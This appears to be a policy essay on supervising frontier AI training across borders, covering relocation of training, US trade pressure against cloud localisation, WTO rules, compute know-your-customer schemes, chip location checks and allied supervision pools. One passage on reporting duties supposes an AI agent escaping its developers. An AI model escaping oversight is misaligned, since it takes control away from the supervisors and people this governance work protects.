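I expect regulation to push AI training abroad more readily than steel or cement production. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that the most polluting industries are among the hardest to move, which helps explain why environmental rules seem to have little effect on trade. A training run needs chips and power, but not the ore, port and nearby customers that a steel plant needs, and the developer can send the finished model home in minutes.

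The same rate of relocation may also do more harm in AI than in climate policy. If higher emissions abroad offset 14% of a country's emission cuts, the country still achieves 86% of the reduction it wanted. If one in seven frontier developers (also about 14%) trains abroad, the supervisor may no longer oversee the most dangerous training run, because the developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to leave.

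### The argument over flight

Heim and colleagues write that their plan for oversight through compute providers can succeed only if many countries adopt it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. But their plan makes moving abroad a less effective way to avoid oversight, because it focuses on the company that owns the data centres rather than the site. An American duty on Microsoft, for example, could also cover its data centres in Norway. American companies run about three quarters of the foreign data-centre investment with a known operator, which leaves developers far fewer large clusters to move to.

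In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" if individual American states passed their own AI laws. This could happen without any company moving, because developers that obey the laws would lose ground to Chinese competitors that don't have to. OpenAI has an interest in the argument, since it would have to obey those laws itself, but the mechanism is real. The effect is weaker where a law binds everyone who sells in the state, provided officials can enforce it against foreign sellers.

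Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. But rich countries have both more regulation and more customers, so investors may be coming for the customers. Abiri also credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Those standards applied to cars on sale, so a carmaker could not avoid them by building its factory elsewhere. The example supports rules tied to market access, but it is little evidence of how developers would respond to a requirement to train AI domestically.

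In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expect parts of the EU's AI Act to have a "Brussels effect", particularly among large American technology companies. The term, from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, describes the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because they do not want to give up the EU market or make two versions of a product. Later events fit their argument fairly well. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but kept doing business in the EU.

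The effect should be strong for a duty such as pre-release testing, because a model tested for Europe has also been tested for every other market. It does not extend as easily to a rule about location. A developer that trains in France to satisfy French law has no reason to train there for its other markets, since it needs only one run. It may also decide that the French market does not justify the effort of complying, which is a greater risk for France acting alone than for the whole EU.

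The answer therefore depends partly on the countries that developers might move to. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that the domestic rules of countries such as India and Singapore will matter a great deal if developers use data centres there to train highly capable models. Most badly governed countries lack the electricity and chips for frontier training, so the paper's opening warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology", is too strong in this case. Malaysia does have the electricity and chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

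## How do other governments respond?

Malaysia's disclosure plan would make the American remote access rule easier to enforce. Governments have usually been less helpful when a foreign rule limited their access to chips or shut their companies out of a market. Some have lobbied against the rule or threatened tariffs. Others have adopted similar rules, withheld materials needed by the country that imposed the rule, or funded their own alternatives. Any of these reactions could harm that country more than closer supervision benefits it.

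### How both sides can end up worse off

Suppose two countries of equal size are each considering a rule that frontier AI must run with domestic providers. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a country gains 2 by adopting the rule, because its supervisor gets more control. It loses 3 if the other country adopts the rule, because its providers lose foreign customers and its users lose access to foreign capacity.

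| | B stays open | B localises |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays open** | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B 2 |
| **A localises** | A 2, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

A is better off by 2 if it localises, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both localise and each ends at −1, although each would have had 0 if both had stayed open. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Ervin described among countries that ring-fence banks.

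The trap disappears if the supervisory gain is more than 3. If it were 4, both countries would still localise, but each would end at 1, which is better than staying open. A government that thinks domestic supervision could prevent a catastrophe may well value it that highly. One that mainly wants more business for its own cloud companies has less reason to, since those companies would lose their foreign customers to retaliation.

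The two countries could instead agree to stay open, but each would still be tempted to break the agreement. If the numbers are yearly and B retaliates after one year, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year, so it is worse off overall from the fourth year on. If B needs three years to build its own data centres before it can retaliate, A gains 6 first and is not worse off overall until the tenth year, which is further ahead than most politicians plan.

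An agreement to share inspection records could also reduce the temptation to localise. If sharing gave each supervisor 1.5 of the 2 that localisation provides, a country would gain only 0.5 by breaking the agreement, and a small penalty would deter it.

American companies sell a great deal of cloud computing in Europe, but European companies sell little in the United States. If the United States copied a European ownership rule, Europe might therefore lose only 0.2, less than its gain of 2. It could lose 3 from a tariff on European cars, which would outweigh that gain. This helps explain why the US government has mostly answered foreign cloud rules with trade pressure.

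### The American list of trade barriers

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes a yearly list of foreign practices it considers barriers to American exports. The 2026 National Trade Estimate (USTR, 2026), sent to the president and Congress on 31 March, lists more than 30 countries for restrictions on data or cloud services, with new entries for Canada's sovereign cloud plan, Bolivia's storage rules and Colombia's public purchasing. Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*, found about 50% more references to cloud computing and data localisation in it than in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition did not contain the term "sovereign cloud" or mention Canada in this connection.

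USTR also objected to governments' support for their domestic AI industries. Its new entry on Japan criticizes a ¥72.5 billion computing infrastructure subsidy that largely excludes foreign companies. It also complained that South Korea's science ministry had opened tenders for AI chips and cloud services only to Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counts five jurisdictions besides the EU whose AI policies USTR now treats as trade barriers.

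Geist, a Canadian law professor, criticises USTR for listing Canada's proposal beside China's ban on foreign cloud providers, and for never mentioning the CLOUD Act as a reason for such rules. The criticism is fair if the list is used as a guide to policy, but USTR's job is to record what hinders American exporters, whatever the motive. His count measures American attention to the rules rather than how much business is lost because of them.

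The list carries no penalty, but USTR uses it in negotiations. El Salvador used to require companies to store credit histories on site. It changed its law in 2025 to allow cloud storage, after American officials raised the matter in trade talks. USTR presents this as a success. However, a small country that depends on the American market is easy to pressure, and the EU has much more bargaining power.

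American trade associations had wanted this kind of pressure for years. In May 2023 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, joined other groups in asking Washington to oppose ownership limits in a draft EU security label for cloud services. In *U.S. Industry Raises Concerns on European Cloud Services Scheme* (2023), CCIA describes the limits as incompatible with the EU's trade obligations and argues that American providers make the European market more resilient. The US Chamber of Commerce has raised similar objections to European sovereignty requirements. CCIA (2026) welcomed the US Trade Representative's attention to cloud restrictions.

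Both associations represent companies that would lose sales. Their point about resilience has some support, since American data centres abroad protected Ukraine's records, but it does not address the fear that the United States could cut off access.

EU officials dropped the ownership limits from the draft label in 2024. American lobbying may have contributed, but several EU governments had also opposed the limits. Two years later, the Commission put ownership tests into the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, so if the lobbying worked, it only delayed the limits.

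### Tariff threats

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs if it finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. In December 2025 USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over what it considered discrimination against American ones. It named companies including the software maker SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. This threat was closer to a mirror-image rule than a tariff would be, although USTR was objecting to EU regulation of technology companies in general.

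The threats of 2026 had other causes too. On 21 July, members of Congress asked for a Section 301 investigation of the EU's laws on digital competition and online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later, Trump announced an investigation and promised a "substantial" tariff after the EU fined Google €890 million (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). USTR had not formally opened the investigation when the Greek news site Insider.gr described the EU's response that summer. Trump has also threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

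On 25 November USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* reports that USTR's stated reason was excess manufacturing capacity, and that the rate could rise to 20% if USTR is dissatisfied with consultations or with how the EU keeps its existing commitments. A dispute over cloud services could affect that judgement, because the two sides promised in August 2025 to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers". None of these steps was aimed at a cloud rule, so they don't count as retaliation against one.

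The EU has mostly tried to buy time through dialogue, as Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, described its approach to Politico. If the United States imposed tariffs to force a change in EU law, the EU's 2023 anti-coercion law would allow it to restrict American companies' access to public contracts and services markets, including the cloud market that the tariffs were meant to keep open.

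### The cable of November 2026

The State Department has opposed the cloud rules more directly. In a 23 November cable reviewed by Reuters, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act abroad. He said France's SecNumCloud and the EU's proposed act could keep American companies out of government and critical infrastructure contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*. He also cited discussions in Malaysia as a sign that the concern was spreading beyond Europe. Diplomats were to raise the matter with foreign governments before 19 December.

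Rubio wanted them to stress that American requests for data go through the Justice Department and the courts, and to contrast this with Chinese law, which he said offers companies no effective appeal. The contrast may reassure governments worried about disclosure, but it doesn't address the risk of losing the service. Canada's proposal, for instance, would exclude providers subject to foreign laws that could interrupt the service. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, says USTR left this condition out of its complaint.

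The Commission disputed Rubio's account, telling Reuters that its proposal balances European technological sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners (Biometric Update, *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*). But an American company could not count on that openness, because the Commission would decide which countries qualify.

Newsmax's *US Orders Diplomats to Fight Data Sovereignty Initiatives* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an earlier, broader order from Rubio, a cable of 18 February that told diplomats to track and oppose "unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates". The lobbying may have made Europeans more suspicious. Mathilde Velliet, a researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks it strengthens the impression that American technology companies and the Trump administration work closely together, which is one reason Europeans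 give for wanting their own providers.

### Reactions to the AI Diffusion Framework

US allies complained when the United States imposed restrictions. On 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the framework, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern about limits on chip sales to some EU states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The framework also fit poorly with the EU's single market, since it let chips flow almost freely to Germany but put a quota on Poland, across an open border. The Polish government objected to being placed in the middle group. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised to protect Chinese interests.

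Those protests happened, but the more serious consequences that critics described were predictions. In February 2025 Brad Smith of Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, and that China would benefit. Others expected the control on closed models to send users to open ones. They had an example in DeepSeek, which had published the weights of its R1 model in January, a week after BIS issued the framework.

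BIS never enforced the framework, so Smith's prediction was never tested. In the short run, China could not have replaced many American chips. BIS's new head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. If 20 middle-group countries had each wanted 50,000 chips beyond their quota, they would have needed a million. The prediction was more plausible for later years, when Chinese factories would have had time to expand.

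In May 2025, a week after BIS announced the end of the framework, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips. The government withdrew the statement within a day or so, after it drew attention in Washington. Because of this timing, the episode is weak evidence that the framework pushed countries toward Chinese technology. Chinese open models did spread widely after 2025, but price and quality explain this better than the framework does, since the models also spread in the United States, where the framework had restricted nobody's access.

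### China keeps foreign chips out

China has answered American chip controls with restrictions on the same products. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on the others case by case.

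China restricted foreign chips because American controls since 2022 had convinced it not to rely on them, and because the government wanted customers for its own manufacturers. It was not responding to the Diffusion Framework, which BIS had dropped six months earlier. The effect on the United States is still similar to retaliation, because Nvidia loses sales and Washington loses some of its power to threaten to cut off supply. Chinese developers are less affected than they appear to be, since companies such as ByteDance can still use Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

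China has also withheld materials. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and chipmaking equipment, shortly after the United States had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. That November the two governments suspended the rare earth controls and the subsidiary rule in a truce, which was possible because each side controlled something the other could not quickly replace.

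The Dutch intervention in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, is the closest case to a government being punished for asserting control over a technology company at home. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself power to block the company's decisions because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish about 70% of the company's products. Carmakers ran short of simple chips, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

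Nexperia's cheap components are unrelated to frontier AI, but a supervisor that takes powers over a foreign-owned compute provider should still expect the owner's government to look for whatever the host country cannot do without. For most countries, that would be chips, software updates or access to a hosted model.

Third countries can be drawn in as well. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, Appleton points out that new American trade agreements require partners to adopt equivalents of American restrictions on technology for countries outside the agreement. A partner that complies risks Chinese retaliation for a rule it did not choose. In November 2025, China's commerce ministry told Malaysia that it had serious concerns about Malaysia's agreement.

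### Paying for an alternative

Governments can also respond by reducing their dependence. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years for sovereign cloud services to EU institutions. At €30,000 per chip, that would buy about 1,000 advanced AI chips a year, with nothing left for power or staff. The money may be enough for ordinary office systems, but it will not produce a European host for frontier models. Japan's subsidy is larger, at roughly $460 million. Spent entirely on chips at $30,000 each, it would buy about 15,000, less than half the number in ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

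Governments can also protect the providers they already have. The Netherlands blocked the American technology company Kyndryl from buying the Dutch cloud provider Solvinity for about €100 million, because Solvinity runs infrastructure for DigiD, the system Dutch residents use to log in to public services. The government confirmed its decision on 13 October 2026. Biometric Update notes that there is no public evidence of American authorities seeking DigiD data, so the decision was a precaution. It cost the Dutch state much less than building a new provider would have.

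Private companies are moving in the same direction. Reuters reported on 30 November that large European and Asian banks plan to invest more in sovereign cloud services and domestic data centres. This reaction is slower than a tariff and does less immediate damage. But it may outlast a tariff, which a government can lift in a day, because a bank that has spent years moving its systems to a local provider has little reason to move them back.

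### What trade law permits

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) list the services they open to foreign companies. For a listed service, Article XVI forbids certain limits on market access, and Article XVII requires members to treat foreign providers no worse than their own. The EU has made broad commitments on computer services, which probably cover cloud computing.

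The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argues that sovereignty requirements in the EU's draft security label likely break both articles because they amount to a quota of zero for foreign suppliers. The idea comes from a 2005 ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body that an American ban on online gambling from abroad was in effect a zero quota. The think tank wants the US Trade Representative to raise the matter in talks and at the WTO, but advises against retaliatory tariffs.

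The three forms of a domestic-supervision requirement would raise different problems if a country imposed them on private companies after opening its market to computer services.

| Form | Effect on a foreign provider | Likely conflict with GATS |
|---|---|---|
| Location rule | cannot serve from machines abroad | market access |
| Establishment rule | cannot serve without a local company | market access, if the country had promised to allow service from abroad |
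| Ownership rule | cannot serve at all | market access and equal treatment |

Governments have much more freedom when they buy for themselves. GATS exempts services bought for government use from both articles. A separate WTO procurement agreement opens some public contracts to foreign bidders, but it covers only the buyers and services each member lists, and it has an exception for purchases essential to national security. Canada has invoked a national security exception for every stage of its sovereign cloud purchase. The Logic takes this to mean that none of Canada's free trade agreements would obstruct the purchase.

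*Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a Canadian policy report, argues that Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico also leaves room for such criteria, because it has exceptions for national security, law enforcement and public policy. The argument is convincing for public purchasing, but a Canadian rule for private AI developers would be harder to defend, because the agreement forbids each country from requiring companies to use computing facilities on its territory as a condition of doing business there. Canada would probably have to rely on the security exception, which lets each country take the measures it considers necessary.

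The security exception in GATS is narrower. It covers military supplies, nuclear materials, and measures taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may check whether such an emergency exists, although the country invoking the exception has wide discretion over how to respond. The fear that a friendly government might cut off a service would probably not count as such an emergency. The United States relies on a similar exception for goods to defend its chip controls, which China challenged at the WTO in 2022.

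Even a clear breach of WTO rules may have no consequences. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case undecided by appealing. As a result, countries depend more on bargaining power than on treaty text. American tariffs under Section 301 may also break WTO rules. A panel found in 2020 that the tariffs on China did, but they stayed in force.

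A government that wants to comply with GATS could defend a requirement to train and host frontier AI under domestic supervision as a measure to protect public order or human life, which the agreement allows. It would have to show that the requirement was necessary. A government challenging the requirement could win by identifying a less restrictive measure that was reasonably available and worked as well, such as a right to inspect foreign data centres.

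## Can a supervisor get the same hold without dictating location?

A right to inspect foreign data centres would let a supervisor enter them without forcing the provider to relocate. Governments could also rely on a trusted foreign supervisor, require providers to check their customers, track chips, or limit trade with countries that supervise AI badly. Some of these substitutes are partly in force, while others have not been put into practice.

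### Recognising a foreign supervisor

Under recognition, France would accept an American provider because it judged American supervision good enough, as the EU does with London's clearing houses. French inspectors could join American ones on visits to Virginia, read the same usage records and receive the same incident reports. That would give France most of the information it could get from a provider based in France.

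The power to halt a training run is harder to share. The two supervisors could agree that a provider must pause a suspicious run for 24 hours if either asks, and that only the American supervisor can extend the pause. The developer could resume from a saved state, so the pause would lengthen a 90-day run by about 1%. The agreement would also need to limit requests, since France could otherwise repeatedly pause the runs of its own developers' competitors.

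Recognition works only if the foreign supervisor collects the right information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) shows how much national reporting duties differ, including in who must receive a report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if the developer doesn't file one. If France wanted a report within a day of an AI agent escaping, and American law required only a yearly summary, French officials would be relying on a supervisor that might not know about the escape. The United States also has no federal system for supervising training runs, so France would have little to recognise.

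Governments have taken only preliminary steps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on cross-border cooperation, based partly on whether the national accreditation body has joined an international arrangement for accepting certificates and whether the government has signed a cooperation agreement on AI. A country could meet both criteria and still have no right to enter a foreign data centre. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests building on the network of government AI safety institutes, which then covered ten countries and the EU. The institutes test models, so inspecting data centres would be new work for them.

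### Checking the customer

Banks have to find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. It would apply when a customer's total operations exceed a threshold, and a provider can calculate that total from its bills without looking at the customer's data. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for 90 days.

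A provider would have to verify any customer approaching the threshold. It would identify the company, its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%, and ask what the compute is for. It would have to report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off rented compute at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip.

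The scheme, like other checks by providers, would not reveal whether a model is dangerous, and customers could evade it. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. A developer could similarly split a training run among providers. Egan and Heim suggest extending the duty to developers that own their data centres.

Banking also shows that such a duty needs penalties. American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. The banking rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but a compute scheme should cost far less because it would cover only a handful of customers.

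In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report their large training runs. It had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power to control how foreign users reach American-controlled chips over a network. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the House passed the bill in January 2026 but the Senate had not voted by the end of July. The bill would let BIS choose which chips, uses and countries to control. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

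BIS has already acted without waiting for the bill, and its November rule on remote access requires a chip supplier to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Customer checks are therefore the most readily available substitute for dictating location. But they screen for owners from China and other embargoed countries, so a Californian developer could train a dangerous model without triggering them.

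### Tracking the chips

A supervisor can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. It could still be in Malaysia, so the test is better at ruling out a distant country than at identifying a building. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can also delay it.

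The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, explains that suppliers could check location through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also judged them the cheapest.

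The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this can work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put it in writing. In mid-November the Senate was still considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill.

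Nvidia has since acted without the law. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November Nvidia said some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each had the computing power of three H100s, that would be only about 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect sites in person but has not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply.

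The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let the United States export more chips, because officials could concentrate on smuggling instead of restricting whole countries. This is a good argument about smuggling, but the chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia would pass every location check, because they are where they should be and the customer is elsewhere. The bill also would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect.

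A supervisor could learn more by testing whether chips are busy. Belfield describes a proposal to send random chips a mathematical task with a deadline. A chip that misses the deadline may be working on an unreported training run. The auditor can tell whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for.

How far a supervisor can trust such answers depends on who controls the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a domestic regulator and a treaty inspectorate need very different things from chip hardware. A domestic regulator can send someone to check an odd reading, but treaty inspectors may be dealing with a government that helped to falsify it.

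### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. A state would earn its certificate by supervising AI to an agreed standard. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and ban exports of specialised chips to those states. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so that no member could profit by trading with outsiders.

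If this worked, a French supervisor would need to know only that a developer was training in a certified country, rather than hold powers in every country where it might train. The developer could choose any certified country with cheap electricity, but would lose its supply of chips and many of its customers if it moved to an uncertified one.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to similar international bodies in civil aviation, shipping and money laundering, which monitor whether states adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards on money laundering, publishes a list of high-risk countries and asks its members to treat companies from those countries with extra caution. In August 2023 it singled out North Korea, Iran and Myanmar for the strongest measures. None of the three is a major financial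 centre.

Certification would be hardest to enforce against the countries that matter most for AI. The United States designs most of the chips and China is building its own industry, so neither has much to fear from losing its certificate. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to give up American chips and models to enforce the rule.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can see that a container holds car parts, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design them. The ban would be easier to apply to direct access to a model, since the seller has to deal with customers and take payments.

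No such organisation exists. Belfield, who proposes a similar link between certification and chip imports, thinks building one could take years or decades. The United States has begun to use trade pressure by itself. According to The Vanguard USA, the November rule includes a warning that Washington may use import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. A country facing that threat must satisfy American officials, whereas certification would require it to meet a common standard it had helped to write.

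### An allied pool

A smaller group of countries could treat one another's data centres as domestic. Each member would let the others' supervisors inspect sites on its territory and would enforce their orders through its own courts. A Danish hospital could then use machines in Finland under almost the same legal protection as machines in Denmark, and a fire or blackout in Denmark would not stop them. In the earlier example of three hosting sites, moving one abroad cut the risk of losing all three about 65-fold.

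The members would have to decide who can order a halt. Suppose five supervisors independently examine the same provider. Each has a 60% chance of detecting a real violation and a 2% chance per year of ordering a halt by mistake.

| Who can order a halt | Chance of stopping a real violation | Chance of a mistaken halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99% | 9.6% |
| Any two together | 91% | 0.4% |

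Requiring two supervisors to agree removes almost all the mistakes and still stops most violations. A government could reasonably prefer the top row for a training run that might be catastrophic, because a mistaken pause delays the run by a few days, but the bottom row looks better for a model that hospitals depend on.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Framework treated the United States and 18 allies as one area for training but did not pool their supervision. Belfield goes further, proposing a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. He argues that the project would be more legitimate and secure than one run by a single state or company. But it would put the most advanced models in very few places, so a single theft could expose more of them.

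An allied pool gives little protection against its largest member. If the pool includes the United States and depends on American providers, an American order could affect every country in it.

### A data embassy for a model

Estonia has kept copies of important state registers in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017. The servers are in a government-owned data centre, but Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter the rooms and cannot seize the data. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025) presents this "data embassy" as protection against occupation or disruption. Amazon's cloud arm supported the research. Jarnecki considers dependence on foreign providers a more serious danger than the CLOUD Act, and a data embassy on rented American machines would leave that dependence in place. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would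 let other governments set up similar sites there.

A data embassy could easily store a frontier model, because a terabyte of weights fits on a single drive.

The embassy could also run the model for essential users. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some users' requests. If one such server can handle 200 requests at a time, and a small country's ministries and hospitals send 10,000 at peak, the embassy would need 50 servers with 400 chips. These would draw about 0.8 megawatts including cooling and take up a large room in an ordinary data centre. Serving the whole population could take many times as many servers.

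The embassy's 400 B200s could not train a frontier model in a practical time, because they would need about nine years to perform 10²⁶ operations. This should reassure the host country. Its supervisor could not enter the embassy to stop a dangerous run, so it would want to limit the number of chips inside.

The law is a bigger obstacle than the hardware. Estonia's embassy has shown that the arrangement works for records such as the land register, which Estonia owns, but a government would need a foreign developer's permission to hold that company's weights and would have to negotiate the terms. Immunity would keep Luxembourg's police out, but it would not override the developer's licence or an American order to the developer. The developer might also refuse to leave its most valuable property in a room where neither its own staff nor the local police could investigate a theft. The plan is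 much easier with a published model or one that the country's own developers have trained.

### Four options in one country

An invented country relies heavily on an American developer's model and needs 10,000 chips to run it. Hospitals, the power grid and other essential services use 3,000 of them. The country has two large data centres with 4,000 chips each. A domestic company owns the northern one and an American provider owns the southern one. The American provider also supplies the remaining 2,000 chips from neighbouring countries, where it has another 4,000 to spare.

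The country can adopt a location rule or an establishment rule, recognise American supervision, or join a pool with four neighbours. Each neighbour has promised to lend it 1,000 chips owned by non-American companies. In the cut-off, the American government orders its companies to stop serving the country. The figures assume that the northern site and the neighbours' providers already have a working copy of the model.

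| Option | Chips in ordinary times | In a foreign cut-off | After losing one home site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location rule | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Establishment rule | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Recognition | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Allied pool | 10,000 | up to 8,000 | 10,000 |

In ordinary times the location rule leaves the country 2,000 chips short until someone builds more, but it lets the country's inspectors enter every building that serves its users. An establishment rule gives the supervisor a local company to fine, as the EU's subsidiary duty does for critical technology suppliers. With recognition, it receives the American supervisor's reports, which may be its only information about how the developer trained the model. None of the four options lets it stop a training run in Texas on its own authority.

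In a cut-off, the first three options leave the country with the same 4,000 chips in the north. That is enough for essential services, but only because the northern site has a copy of the model. The pool could provide up to 4,000 more, but if the American order also covered the neighbours, they would probably keep their chips.

The location rule does worst after a fire, because it forbids the country to use the spare chips located abroad. Under the other three options, the provider can replace the whole lost site if its spare chips are still free. In the worst case, a fire in the north during a cut-off, the location rule, the establishment rule and recognition would leave no chips running the model, while the pool could still supply 4,000.

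### If the partner does not help

The pool's figures depend on neighbours keeping a promise in a crisis, when they may need the chips themselves. Recognition has the same weakness, because a government that orders a cut-off is unlikely to keep sharing inspection reports. The country can reduce the danger by settling as much as possible beforehand, so that fewer people abroad have to make decisions during the crisis.

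The northern data centre could hold an encrypted domestic copy of the model and update it every three months. To protect the developer, the parties could split the key into three parts, held by the developer, the country's supervisor and a court in an allied country. Any two parts would unlock the copy, so the supervisor and the court could still use it if the American government forbade the developer to help. A thief would need the copy and two parts of the key.

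The developer would want payment and a contract that limited the copy to essential services during a cut-off. Washington could forbid such contracts in future, but it no longer has an export control on model weights. The copy would slowly become outdated, but a hospital would much rather have an older model than none.

**Tested failover abroad.** Failover means switching users to a backup when the main system stops. If the home sites fail in 1.5% of years, a backup that works half the time reduces the yearly risk of losing the service to 0.75%, and one that works 95% of the time reduces it to 0.075%. The country can find out how reliable its backup is by running the hospitals' AI from the foreign site for a day, several times a year. These tests can reveal an expired password, a missing permission or a neighbour that has quietly given the chips to someone else. Between tests, the neighbours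 can use the chips for research jobs that can be stopped at a few minutes' notice.

A regulator could approve emergency data transfers in peacetime. Banks in the UAE had to wait up to nine days after the drone strikes for permission to move data abroad. A waiver might let a hospital send specified records to a specified foreign site once its home system has been down for four hours, and expire after 30 days unless the regulator renews it. The hospital would have to report the move but would not need further approval. Patients or their representatives could also challenge the terms beforehand, which is hardly possible during a missile attack.

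These preparations help much more with hosting than with training. France can keep a copy of a model in case a foreign government withdraws it. But if an American developer started a dangerous training run in Texas, French officials would still need someone in the United States to stop it. Even the 24-hour pause would work only if American law required the provider to obey, and Congress or the president could withdraw that requirement.
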